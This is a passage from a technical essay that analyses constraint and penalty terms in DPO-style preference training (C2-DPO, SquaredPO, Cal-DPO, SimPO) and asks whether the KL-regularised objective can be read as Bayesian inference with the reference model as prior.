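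The paper develops two choices of $\varphi$. The logarithmic constraint, $\varphi(x)=\log x$, keeps the product of the two probabilities fixed, and the identity constraint, $\varphi(x)=x$, keeps their sum fixed. In the running example, the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, and the loss requires the preferred answer to be 20 times as probable as the rejected one. The identity constraint keeps the total at 0.03, so the rejected answer gets a probability of about 0.0014. The table lists three other functions that also meet the conditions of the proof.

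| $\varphi(x)$ | What stays fixed | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | Sum of squares | 0.022 | 0.0011 |
| $x$ (identity) | Sum | 0.029 | 0.0014 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | Sum of square roots | 0.039 | 0.0019 |
| $\log x$ (logarithmic) | Product | 0.063 | 0.0032 |
| $-1/x$ | Sum of reciprocals | 0.14 | 0.0070 |

All five rows have the same DPO loss, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another. The theorem only restricts the preferred answer's probability to between 0.02 and 0.2, and any value in that range can be obtained with some power of $x$.

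The choice matters more for answers of realistic length. In the printer example from Lan and colleagues, the preferred answer started with a log-probability of −14.3 and the rejected answer with −43.4. Asadi and colleagues note that under the identity constraint the preferred answer can gain at most the rejected answer's reference probability, which here is a relative increase of about two parts in ten trillion. If the labeller had preferred the other answer, the same constraint would have let that answer become four trillion times as likely. The logarithmic constraint lets the preferred answer's probability rise to 1, but the rejected answer's log-probability can then fall by only 14.3 nats (units of natural logarithm). With $\beta = 0.1$, this limits the modelled preference to about 95 per cent.

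### From constraint to penalty

In training, a squared penalty with weight $\lambda$ replaces the hard constraint. For the logarithmic version, this is the penalty on the summed log-ratios that served as an example of a soft constraint in the first section. The identity version needs an extra step, because the probabilities of whole answers are too small for a computer to add directly. Asadi and colleagues use the formula

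$$\log(a+b) = \log a - \log\sigma(\log a - \log b)$$

to compute the logarithm of the sum from the two log-probabilities. The penalty is then the squared difference between this logarithm under the policy and under the reference model.

This step also changes the rule. "The sum stays the same" and "the logarithm of the sum stays the same" are equivalent as hard constraints but not as penalties. If the sum falls from 0.03 to 0.003, the squared difference of the sums is 0.0007 and the squared difference of their logarithms is 5.3.

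The soft form no longer guarantees the behaviour in the theorem, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. The theory also does not determine how large $\lambda$ should be. If the two probabilities in the example could move freely, any positive $\lambda$ would lead to the same solution, because the DPO loss is constant along the line of solutions and the logarithmic penalty is zero at 0.063 and 0.0032. The size of $\lambda$ matters only because a network cannot move each probability separately, a limitation that the exact optimum does not reflect.

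### The C2-DPO experiments

The main experiment trained Zephyr-7B-SFT, an open model that had already completed supervised fine-tuning, on a version of UltraFeedback with one pair of answers per prompt. GPT-4 had scored four answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a randomly selected answer the rejected one.

Asadi and colleagues trained four variants, combining the logarithmic or identity constraint with a squared ($\ell_2$) or absolute-value ($\ell_1$) penalty. All four used $\lambda = 0.0002$. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each variant's answers with those of ordinary DPO on 200 held-out prompts, and the researchers averaged the results over ten random seeds. The logarithmic variants did better than the identity variants, so the researchers tested only the logarithmic ones on MT-Bench, where they scored higher than DPO and three other methods designed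 to prevent probabilities from collapsing: DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and SPPO.

The logarithmic constraint also beat DPO with OLMo-13B-SFT on the same dataset. A separate experiment tested summarisation of Reddit posts about relationships, using GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Claude compared the summaries with those that human raters had preferred. In the first version of the paper, the improvement over the baseline appears at higher sampling temperatures, where the model picks its words more randomly.

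These comparisons support the claim that the logarithmic penalty helps, but they leave the size of the benefit uncertain. The paper plots the win rates and MT-Bench scores without stating their values in the text. With 200 prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points in a single pass, and generating more answers to the same prompts removes only part of that error. In the code printed in both 2025 versions, the variants labelled $\ell_1$ square the violation, and those labelled $\ell_2$ take its absolute value. If the experiments used this code, the labels on the results are swapped.

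### Other hand-set terms

Asadi and colleagues also describe the rival methods. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the reward gap inside the logistic function. The penalty is a weight times

$$\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}\right),$$

so it applies only when the preferred answer has become less likely than under the reference model. In the running example it leaves solution A (0.4 and 0.02) alone and increases the loss of solution B (0.004 and 0.0002). But because the penalty sits inside the logistic function, a larger gap can offset it. With a weight of 1, probabilities of 0.004 and 0.00004 give a recorded win exactly the same loss as solution A. Both probabilities can still collapse, as long as the rejected one collapses faster.

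DPO ignores the absolute size of the implicit rewards, so Cal-DPO adds the squared difference between each answer's implicit reward and its true reward. The true rewards are unknown, so Cal-DPO substitutes 1/2 for every preferred answer and −1/2 for every rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, these targets alone would put the example's probabilities at 0.033 and 0.0061. The targets sum to zero, so they satisfy the logarithmic constraint, but they also fix the gap between the implicit rewards at 1, which corresponds to a 73 per cent preference for every pair. SPPO uses the same targets and drops the DPO loss. IPO pulls only the gap towards a fixed value, 1/2, which corresponds to a 62 per cent preference. This prevents the gap from growing without limit but does not fix the level of the two probabilities.

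Many developers add the loss from supervised fine-tuning, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$, with some weight. This term falls whenever the preferred answer's probability rises. No other term opposes it along the line of solutions, so in the example even a tiny weight would push the exact optimum to the upper end, where the preferred answer has probability 0.95 and the rejected answer 0.048. The rejected answer would then be almost five times as likely as under the reference model.

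### What makes the rules heuristic

The functional form is the most obvious weakness. Asadi and colleagues require $\varphi$ to be monotonic because their proof needs it, and they chose the logarithm after it won more comparisons. That is a reasonable way to decide between two options, but it gives no reason to expect the product of two probabilities to stay constant.

Similarly, a weight of 0.0002 does not describe the labellers, the answers or the reference model, so only the trained model's performance could show that it is too high or too low.

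A more serious problem is that the rules don't specify when they shouldn't apply. A preferred answer should sometimes lose probability, as in the toy case with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but every constraint in the C2-DPO family would force its probability to rise.

Asadi and colleagues interpret the logarithmic version in terms of RLHF. The penalty equals $\lambda/\beta^2$ times the squared sum of the two implicit rewards, so, as they correctly say, it discourages solutions in which both are large and negative. However, an implicit reward is the true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the sum is zero only if the average reward of the two answers happens to equal $\beta\log Z(x)$. In the toy case with $\beta=1$, the sum at the optimum is −0.05 for the best and worst answers, −1.05 for the two worst and 0.95 for the two best, so only the first pair comes close to satisfying the constraint.

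The departures from zero also have a direction. For answers drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference model. If both answers in each pair come from that model, their summed log-ratio averages twice this amount, or −0.65 at the optimum of the toy case. A policy that kept the sum at zero for all such pairs could not have learned anything. Some displacement is therefore unavoidable on data of this kind, and a good rule would have to distinguish it from a collapse. The calculation does not apply directly to UltraFeedback, whose answers come from several other models.

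### The case for keeping them

Arguably, a training rule needs a reliable effect more than a derivation from an explicit prior. A theorem describes the effect of the C2-DPO constraint, and the constraint outperformed DPO in experiments on three models. Weight decay and early stopping have no better justification in most training runs, and few developers object to them.

However, the theorem covers hard constraints and exact optima, while the experiments used a soft penalty with a very small weight. The measured gains therefore neither confirm the theorem nor are explained by it. The experiments show only that this penalty, at this weight, improved these models according to these judges. Without an explanation of why the penalty works, a developer with longer answers or a different kind of preference pair has to tune it again.

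A uniform penalty may also be the wrong tool if particular pairs cause likelihood displacement. Razin et al. (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace displacement to pairs whose preferred and rejected answers have similar embeddings (the network's internal representations of the text). They score each training example by this similarity, and in their experiments, filtering out the examples that contributed most to displacement effectively mitigated the harm. C2-DPO instead applies the same $\lambda$ to every pair.

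### Replacing the penalty with a divergence

Pipano, Sabach and two colleagues, all of whom worked on C2-DPO, have since criticised this kind of penalty. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), they call the added terms "ad-hoc" and object to the extra setting $\lambda$. They propose changing the objective from which DPO starts, so that the loss needs no added term.

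Their method replaces the KL divergence with a more general expression,

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives back the KL divergence. Following the DPO derivation with another $f$ leads to the same loss, except that the slope $f'(t)$ at $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ replaces the log-ratio.

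Pipano and colleagues look for a function $f$ with two properties. The derivation must still work, which for well-behaved functions requires that $f'(t)$ go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, and the minimum of $f$ must lie at $t=1$ or above. For the KL divergence the minimum is at $t=1/e$, so a penalty on the dataset alone can push the probability ratios of the recorded answers down to that value. The researchers choose $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, whose minimum is at 1, and call the resulting method SquaredPO. Its loss is the DPO loss with $\beta$ divided by the answer's current probability ratio, so $\beta$ effectively rises for an answer whose probability falls.

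Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries with $\beta=0.01$, and GPT-4 compared its summaries of 512 validation posts with those of the model before this training. $\chi$PO is another method with a modified divergence.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO (win rate, %) | $\chi$PO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
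| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

SquaredPO resists overtraining much better than DPO, but it barely improves on the untrained model. After one pass, DPO scored slightly higher than SquaredPO on AlpacaEval 2 (29.6 against 29.2 per cent, corrected for length) and about the same on MT-Bench (7.925 against 7.924). The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

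The effect on displacement was clearer. Under DPO, 99.63 per cent of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. Preferred answers still became less likely on the whole under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO.

The new loss still imposes only one equation on two probabilities, so it does not determine both. In the running example with $\beta=1$, the pair 0.02 and 0.0040 minimises it, but so does the pair 0.004 and 0.0017, in which both probabilities have fallen. Pipano and colleagues state that they have proved their condition necessary for preventing displacement but not sufficient. The loss also stops rewarding a preferred answer once it is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and lowers its probability beyond that point, because the slope $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t=e$.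 A 2.7-fold increase is very small for a long answer.

Pipano and colleagues describe the changing $\beta$ as derived from first principles. The loss does follow from the objective, and the method has one fewer setting, but the hand-set choice has moved from the penalty to the divergence. They selected $f$ because its lowest point was in a convenient place, and they say they deliberately picked a nonconvex example to explore the wider class.

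### Is every penalty a prior in disguise?

Another defence of hand-set penalties is that they are already priors. A loss is a negative log-posterior up to a constant, so any penalty $R$ defines a prior proportional to $e^{-R}$. On this view, C2-DPO users have a prior but haven't written it down.

Writing it down is easy. Let $s$ be the sum of the two log-ratios, so that the squared penalty is $\lambda s^2$. Matching it to $s^2/(2\tau^2)$, the penalty that a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\tau$ implies, gives

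$$\tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\lambda}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.0004}} = 50 \text{ nats}.$$

The absolute-value penalty $\lambda|s|$ corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. Its scale is $1/\lambda$, or 5,000 nats.

The two distributions express very different beliefs. In the printer example, DPO lowered the preferred answer by about 107 nats and the rejected one by about 400, so $s$ was about −507, ten standard deviations from the centre of the Gaussian. The squared penalty would be 51, compared with a DPO loss of 0.69 at the start of training. Under the Laplace distribution, about 90 per cent of pairs would have a larger displacement, and the penalty would be only 0.10. Nobody who had thought about plausible displacements would hold both beliefs, or the second one at all. The researchers used the same $\lambda$ for both penalties because it was convenient.

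The Gaussian version can at least be checked against the working criteria from the first section. It treats the two answers alike, so it would be the same if the labeller had chosen the other one, and therefore does not reuse the label already in the likelihood. Its width also means that about 95 per cent of pairs should have a summed log-ratio within 100 nats of zero. One could compare this with the displacement in models that people consider well trained. This would probably show that one width cannot suit all answers, since log-ratios add up over words and usually spread more widely for long answers.

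The prior implied by the penalty cannot be normalised. The penalty depends only on the sum of the two log-ratios, not on their difference, so the prior is flat over the reward gap and integrates to infinity. A separate proper prior on the gap would fix this.

Even with the repair, the prior would determine the distribution of $s$, the direction that matters. The likelihood depends only on the gap, so the data leave that distribution unchanged, apart from the limit that probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The MAP estimate is $s=0$, which again gives 0.063 in the running example. The full posterior is still about 50 nats wide in $s$, so it leaves the level of the two probabilities almost completely unknown, whereas the trained model has a single value.

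The identity penalty also treats both answers alike, and its implied prior concerns the total probability of the pair. The other terms fare worse:

| Added term | Uses the label? | What the term amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic penalty | No | A prior on the summed log-ratios |
| Identity penalty | No | A prior on the log of the pair's total probability |
| DPO-Positive | Yes | A change to the likelihood |
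| Cal-DPO targets | Yes | A second likelihood for the same label |
| Supervised loss | Yes | A likelihood for a demonstration |

Cal-DPO's targets depend on which answer won, so they can't be a prior for that comparison. If we read the squared terms as a likelihood, treating each label as a noisy measurement of a reward of 1/2 or −1/2, then the method counts the same evidence twice, because the DPO loss already uses the label. SPPO avoids this double counting by dropping the DPO loss.

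The supervised loss treats the preferred answer as an example of what the ideal policy would write. This additional assumption about how the data arose is false when the labeller chose the better of two poor answers.

DPO-Positive changes the probability of the label itself, and Asadi and colleagues remark that one can view it as DPO with a modified Bradley-Terry model. The modified model is not a proper probability model, because the probabilities of the two possible outcomes need not sum to 1. For solution B with a penalty weight of 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.667 if the first answer wins. If the second answer wins, the penalty applies to that answer instead and the formula gives 0.002, so the total is only 0.669.

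### The choice of scale and of pairs

The peak of a prior density also moves when one changes the scale, as the coin-like example in the first section showed. With a standard deviation of 50 nats, the shift is extreme. Expressing the Gaussian on $s$ as a density over the product of the two probabilities divides the density by that product, which moves the peak from the reference value to $e^{-2500}$ (roughly $10^{-1086}$) times that value. A MAP estimate on this scale would choose the collapse that the penalty should prevent. Both densities express the same belief, so deriving the C2-DPO loss requires a further decision to maximise over log-probabilities.

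The implied prior also depends on which pairs the dataset contains, because this penalty is applied once per comparison, whereas a prior is applied only once. If three labellers judge the same pair, the implied prior's standard deviation shrinks from 50 to 29 nats.

The effect is stronger when an answer occurs in several pairs. Suppose A beats B, and B beats C. The theorem would require B to fall because it lost to A and to rise because it beat C, so no policy can satisfy both the hard constraints and the ratio conditions. Under the logarithmic constraint, the log-ratios of A and B must sum to zero, and so must those of B and C. A and C then have equal log-ratios, although A ranks highest and C lowest. Adding a comparison of A with C makes all three log-ratios zero, so the policy cannot change any of their probabilities. The C2-DPO experiments on UltraFeedback avoided this problem because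 they used the binarised version, which has one pair per prompt.

Priors in regression can sometimes depend on which measurements the researcher made, as long as they do not depend on the results. This makes the dependence on pairs less damaging than the use of labels. But such a prior describes a particular experiment rather than a belief about good answers that one could carry over to the next dataset.

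### Imposing a constraint openly

Posterior regularisation, a method from statistical machine learning, places a constraint on the posterior instead of expressing it as a prior. It leaves the prior and the likelihood unchanged. Among all distributions that meet the constraint, it selects the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary posterior.

The three comparisons from the first section show how this works. The prior $6q(1-q)$ and three wins for A gave a posterior proportional to $q^4(1-q)$, with a mean of 0.71. Suppose that someone insists, for reasons outside the data, that the mean be at most 0.6. The closest distribution that complies has the form

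$$p(q) \propto q^4(1-q)\,e^{-\eta q},$$

with $\eta$ at about 3.9. The algebra is the same as for the reward-minus-KL objective, with the posterior in the place of the reference model. The requirement determines $\eta$, so nobody has to tune it. If A went on to win thirty comparisons out of thirty, the mean would still be 0.6, but $\eta$ would have to grow considerably. Its size therefore measures how strongly the constraint conflicts with the evidence.

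A version for preference pairs would begin with a proper prior over policies and the Bradley-Terry likelihood, then require, for instance, that the summed log-ratio average zero under the posterior. This matches the original C2-DPO constraint more closely than reading the penalty as a Gaussian prior does, because the constraint was always a condition on the finished policy. It would also remove $\lambda$ as a free setting, unless the developer penalised violations instead of forbidding them, which would again require a weight.

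The method does not supply the constraint, so the choice of zero would still need a justification. If the answers come from the reference model, the average cannot be zero for any policy that has changed. The target would have to be negative, and its size would depend on how far the policy should move.

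## Is the reference model already a prior?

For most of the constraints in the previous section, we can find a prior only after the fact, by inferring it from the penalty. The case is stronger for the KL penalty in RLHF, because Korbak and colleagues derive the whole reward-minus-KL objective from Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior.

### The derivation

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several answers if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent it. Even if one answer is the best, a model that can give only that answer has lost its variety and any useful measure of its uncertainty.

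The next step turns the reward into a probability. Shift the rewards so that none is above zero, and let $O$ be a yes-or-no variable, the "optimality variable", with

$$p(O=1\mid y) = e^{r(y)}.$$

If $r(y)$ is the log-probability that an answer is inoffensive, for example, then $O=1$ means that the answer is inoffensive. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the prior, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid O=1) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = p(O=1) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}.$$

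This is the closed-form optimum from the first section with $\beta=1$. For any other $\beta$, $r/\beta$ takes the place of $r$.

A network usually cannot represent this posterior exactly, so training has to approximate it. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\log p(O=1) = \log\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{\pi(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{\pi(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

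The inequality is Jensen's, which states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound, and here it is the reward-minus-KL objective. It is less than $\log p(O=1)$ by exactly $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so maximising it brings the policy as close to the posterior as the network allows.

If we shift the rewards in the first section's toy case from 0, 1 and 2 to −2, −1 and 0, the chances of $O=1$ are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Halving $\beta$ squares these chances, giving 0.02, 0.14 and 1, as if two independent judges both had to approve the answer.

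| Policy | Probabilities | Bound at $\beta=1$ | Bound at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | −1.30 | −2.60 |
| Posterior for $\beta=1$ | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | −0.97 | −1.62 |
| Posterior for $\beta=0.5$ | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | −1.15 | −1.39 |
| Collapsed policy | 0, 0, 1 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

Each posterior has the highest bound for its own $\beta$. The collapsed policy has a lower bound than the untrained reference model at $\beta=1$, but the second-highest bound at $\beta=0.5$.

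A hard rule fits the same scheme. To stop a model from swearing, one sets the likelihood to 0 for answers that contain a curse and to 1 for all others. (The paper's formula swaps these two values by mistake.) The posterior then gives the forbidden answers zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. A constraint on individual answers can therefore be expressed as a likelihood, not only as a prior or a penalty.

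Korbak and colleagues also argue that the KL term accounts for the success of RLHF, rather than reward maximisation. Reinforcement learning degenerates without the term, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which fits a target distribution without maximising a reward, gets comparable results. This supports the view that developers want a target distribution, but it doesn't settle whether the reference model's part in that target is a belief about anything.

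### Gibbs posteriors and the meaning of $\beta$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) restates the result in terms of generalised Bayesian inference. A Gibbs posterior multiplies the prior by $e^{-\eta\ell}$ instead of a likelihood, where $\ell$ is a loss and $\eta$ a positive weight. With $\ell=-r$ and $\eta=1/\beta$, this posterior is again the optimum of the reward-minus-KL objective. This removes the requirement that $e^{r}$ be the probability of some event, so there is no need to shift the rewards below zero.

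$\beta$ then no longer has a natural value. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, $\eta=1$ gives ordinary Bayes. For other losses, the theory does not determine $\eta$. The usual argument for the exponential form is that updating on two losses in turn should give the same result as updating on their sum, and this holds for every $\eta$. Statisticians therefore choose $\eta$ by an outside standard, such as whether the posterior's 95 per cent intervals contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, or whether the posterior predicts new observations well. Both standards need a fact to check against, and the choice of which answer to give has no true value.

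Fan describes $\beta$ as setting how concentrated the posterior is, which explains its effect but not how to choose it. He does identify a practical limit: if developers draw answers from the reference model and weight them by $e^{r/\beta}$, a small $\beta$ gives nearly all the weight to a few answers. In the toy case, the effective sample size is 57 per cent of the nominal size at $\beta=1$ and 30 per cent at $\beta=0.5$. This is a reason not to set $\beta$ too low for a given sample, but it concerns how to compute the posterior, not what the posterior should be.

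One can get further by fixing the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards and $\beta$ by ten changes nothing, so a value of $\beta$ means little on its own. The Bradley-Terry model supplies a unit, because a reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. For any two answers,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\times\left(\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{P(y_2\succ y_1)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

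At $\beta=1$, the policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the labeller's odds. At $\beta=0.1$, the default in Rafailov et al., it raises the labeller's odds to the tenth power before multiplying, as if ten independent labellers had all agreed.

Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed with each other 68 and 72 per cent of the time. If all pairs were equally clear-cut, 72 per cent agreement would mean that a labeller picks the better answer with probability 0.83. If half of the reference model's answers are good, half are bad, and good ones beat bad ones at this rate, the posterior gives a bad answer 17 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$ and about once in nine million answers at $\beta=0.1$.

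Labellers are unreliable in 17 per cent of cases, but no one wants an assistant that gives bad answers that often. The low values of $\beta$ in use make sense if the aim is to give good answers nearly always, but they would be badly overconfident if read as a measure of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers "limited guidance" on such settings.

They also list an unexplained finding from earlier experiments, that average reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The posterior formula explains at least part of this. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference model with standard deviation $s$, the posterior's average reward is higher by $s^2/\beta$ and its KL divergence is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain is therefore $s\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, which is linear in the square root of the divergence. But the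 formula compares posteriors at different values of $\beta$, and the policies along a single training run need not be posteriors. With $s=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the formula also predicts a final average reward ten standard deviations above the starting point. Real answers are very unlikely to reach that, so at such a low $\beta$ something else, such as the length of training, must limit the change.

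Fan differs from Korbak and colleagues on the second step, approximating the posterior. Fan treats methods such as PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, as approximately minimising the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. For the exact objective, the derivation above gives the reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, consistent with Korbak and colleagues. Both divergences have the same minimum if the network can represent the posterior. If it can't, minimising the forward divergence spreads probability over everything the posterior allows, while minimising the reverse divergence may concentrate it on only part of that range.

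### What was observed, and what the prior is about

We ordinarily use Bayes' rule to update on something we have observed, but here we condition on an answer being optimal ($O=1$), which nobody has observed. The rewards come from a model of the labellers, and the developer assumes $O=1$ in training because they want it to be true.

The reading is literally correct for a procedure that draws answers from the reference model and keeps only those a judge accepts, where the judge accepts answer $y$ with probability $e^{r(y)}$. In the toy case with $\beta=1$, the judge accepts 38 per cent of the answers, and the accepted ones have exactly the posterior probabilities. Korbak and colleagues mention this kind of filtering as the simplest way to sample from a posterior. KL-regularised training teaches the policy to directly produce answers that would have passed the filter.

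Preference data cannot supply the judge's acceptance rates, however, because they determine the rewards only up to an additive constant. Subtracting another 1 from every reward would fit the data equally well but cut every acceptance rate to 37 per cent of its former value. The posterior would stay the same, so training is unaffected, but the likelihood can't be read as a specific acceptance rate. If raters also accepted or rejected single answers, those judgements would determine the constant.

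Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), includes a case closer to ordinary conditioning, in which each text really has a score for how well it meets human preferences. Korbak trained models from the start on internet text together with these scores, so that they learned the distribution of text given its score. He reports that this gave better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the other pretraining objectives he tested.

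The second difficulty is that the reference model is a prior over answers and contains no information about how uncertain the rewards are. In the first section, three wins out of three for A gave an infinite maximum-likelihood reward gap. With that gap in the formula, the policy never gives answer B, even if the reference model made B a thousand times more likely than A. A prior over rewards would have kept the gap finite.

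An ordinary prior would fade as data accumulated, but the reference model would still count for as much after a million comparisons as before, because $\beta$ fixes its weight. A fixed weight is correct Bayesian behaviour for the filter, where there is one answer and one verdict to update on. In learning from preferences, however, a prior's job is to hold back conclusions until there are enough data, and the KL penalty cannot do that.

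Of the four working criteria, the reward-minus-KL objective clearly meets the third, since it follows from Bayes' rule without an added step. It meets the first for acceptance judgements but not for the comparisons that labellers make. Whether it meets the second depends on how developers obtained the reference model. The reference model is a normalised distribution, but where no suitable fine-tuned model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by training on the preferred answers, which uses the labels twice, once to build the reference model and again in preference optimisation. The objective fails the fourth criterion whenever developers choose $\beta$ by benchmark score.

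### Is DPO a MAP estimate?

A prior over policies would be a different object, and one paper says that DPO already has one. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, train a strong model on sequences of actions by a weaker model in simulated shopping, science and household tasks. In an appendix they describe DPO as the MAP estimate of the strong policy under the prior

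$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where the weak model is the reference. The likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model with implicit rewards. The negative log-posterior is therefore

$$-\sum_{i}\log\sigma(g_i) + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{constant},$$

where $g_i$ is the difference between the implicit rewards in pair $i$. The DPO loss contains only the first term, so DPO gives a maximum-likelihood estimate of the policy and not a MAP estimate.

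Ye and colleagues' printed loss does include a separate KL term, so their claim comes closer to fitting it. But the loss averages over the pairs, whereas a log-posterior sums over them. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, each with reference probability one half, and $\beta=1$. The modelled chance that A wins a comparison then equals the policy's probability of A.

| What training minimises | Probability of A after 3 wins in 3 | After 30 wins in 30 |
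|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | towards 1 | towards 1 |
| Negative log-posterior (sum plus KL) | 0.958 | above 0.9999 |
| Average loss plus KL | 0.782 | 0.782 |

Only the middle row behaves like a posterior, giving a finite answer that changes as data arrive. The average loss corresponds to a prior whose strength grows with the number of pairs, and such a prior is a penalty in the sense of the first section.

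Using the sum would repair the derivation and give a proper MAP estimate with a real prior over policies. At the usual settings, however, that prior would be weak. With the toy reference model and $\beta=0.1$, even the policy that puts all its probability on the least likely answer has 85 per cent of the highest prior density. The same $\beta$ would also have to set both the scale of the implicit rewards and the strength of the prior, and Bayes' rule gives no reason for the two to be equal.

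The choice of $\beta$ mattered a good deal in Ye and colleagues' experiments. On the science tasks, the strong model scored 53.6 after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised this score to 54.9 with $\beta=0.1$ but lowered it to 49.2 with $\beta=0.5$. The weak model, used as the reference, scored 41.2 on the same tasks, so giving it more weight would plausibly hold the strong model back. It is odd to call the weak model a prior when the training is meant to improve on it.

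### A uniform prior

If the reference model is a prior, a different distribution might be a better one. The obvious neutral choice gives every answer the same probability. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive most of SimPO from this choice. SimPO is a popular method that trains on preference pairs without a reference model.

They replace the KL penalty with a bonus $\alpha H(\pi)$, where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is. Since $H(\pi)$ equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, this is the old objective with a uniform prior. The optimum is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\alpha}$, and the steps of the DPO derivation give the loss

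$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

SimPO also divides each log-probability by the length of the answer and subtracts a fixed margin $\gamma$ from the difference. Çağatan and Akgün say that these two changes do not come from the derivation.

The length division can nearly be derived, though. Suppose the bonus for each answer is $-\alpha\log\pi(y)/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens (word pieces). At the optimum,

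$$r(y) = \frac{\alpha}{|y|}\big(\log\pi(y) + 1\big) + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It cancels when one takes the difference of two rewards. What is left is SimPO's difference plus $\alpha(1/|y_w| - 1/|y_l|)$, which for $\alpha=2$ and answers of 50 and 100 tokens is only 0.02. But the uniform prior is gone. Solving for the policy gives $\pi(y)=\exp\big(|y|(r(y)-\lambda)/\alpha-1\big)$, in which the factor $e^{-\lambda|y|/\alpha}$ acts as a preference over lengths. Because $\lambda$ depends on the rewards, nobody could have written that preference down before seeing the evidence.

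The margin has the same defect as DPO-Positive in the previous section. If $\gamma=0.5$ and the policy scores two answers equally, each has a modelled chance of 0.38 of beating the other, so the two chances add up to 0.76 instead of 1.

A uniform distribution over text is also a strange prior. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 53 tokens per answer, all but about one in 50,000 possible answers have the full length, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Çağatan and Akgün tested this prior in online training, where a model learns from answers it generates itself. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using a length-normalised entropy bonus with six weights.

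| Model size | Learning rate | Result with the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10^{-6}$ | Overoptimised at every weight |
| 1 billion | $10^{-7}$ | Stable and better than before training |
| 2.8 billion | $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | Overoptimised at every weight |
| 6.9 billion | $10^{-6}$ | Overoptimised |
| 6.9 billion | $10^{-7}$ | Stable |

A model is overoptimised when it has learned to score higher on the reward model while its summaries stayed the same or got worse. Ordinary KL-regularised training was stable at the higher rate of $10^{-6}$ for all three sizes. In the stable runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, the entropy bonus made little difference, since a weight of zero did about as well.

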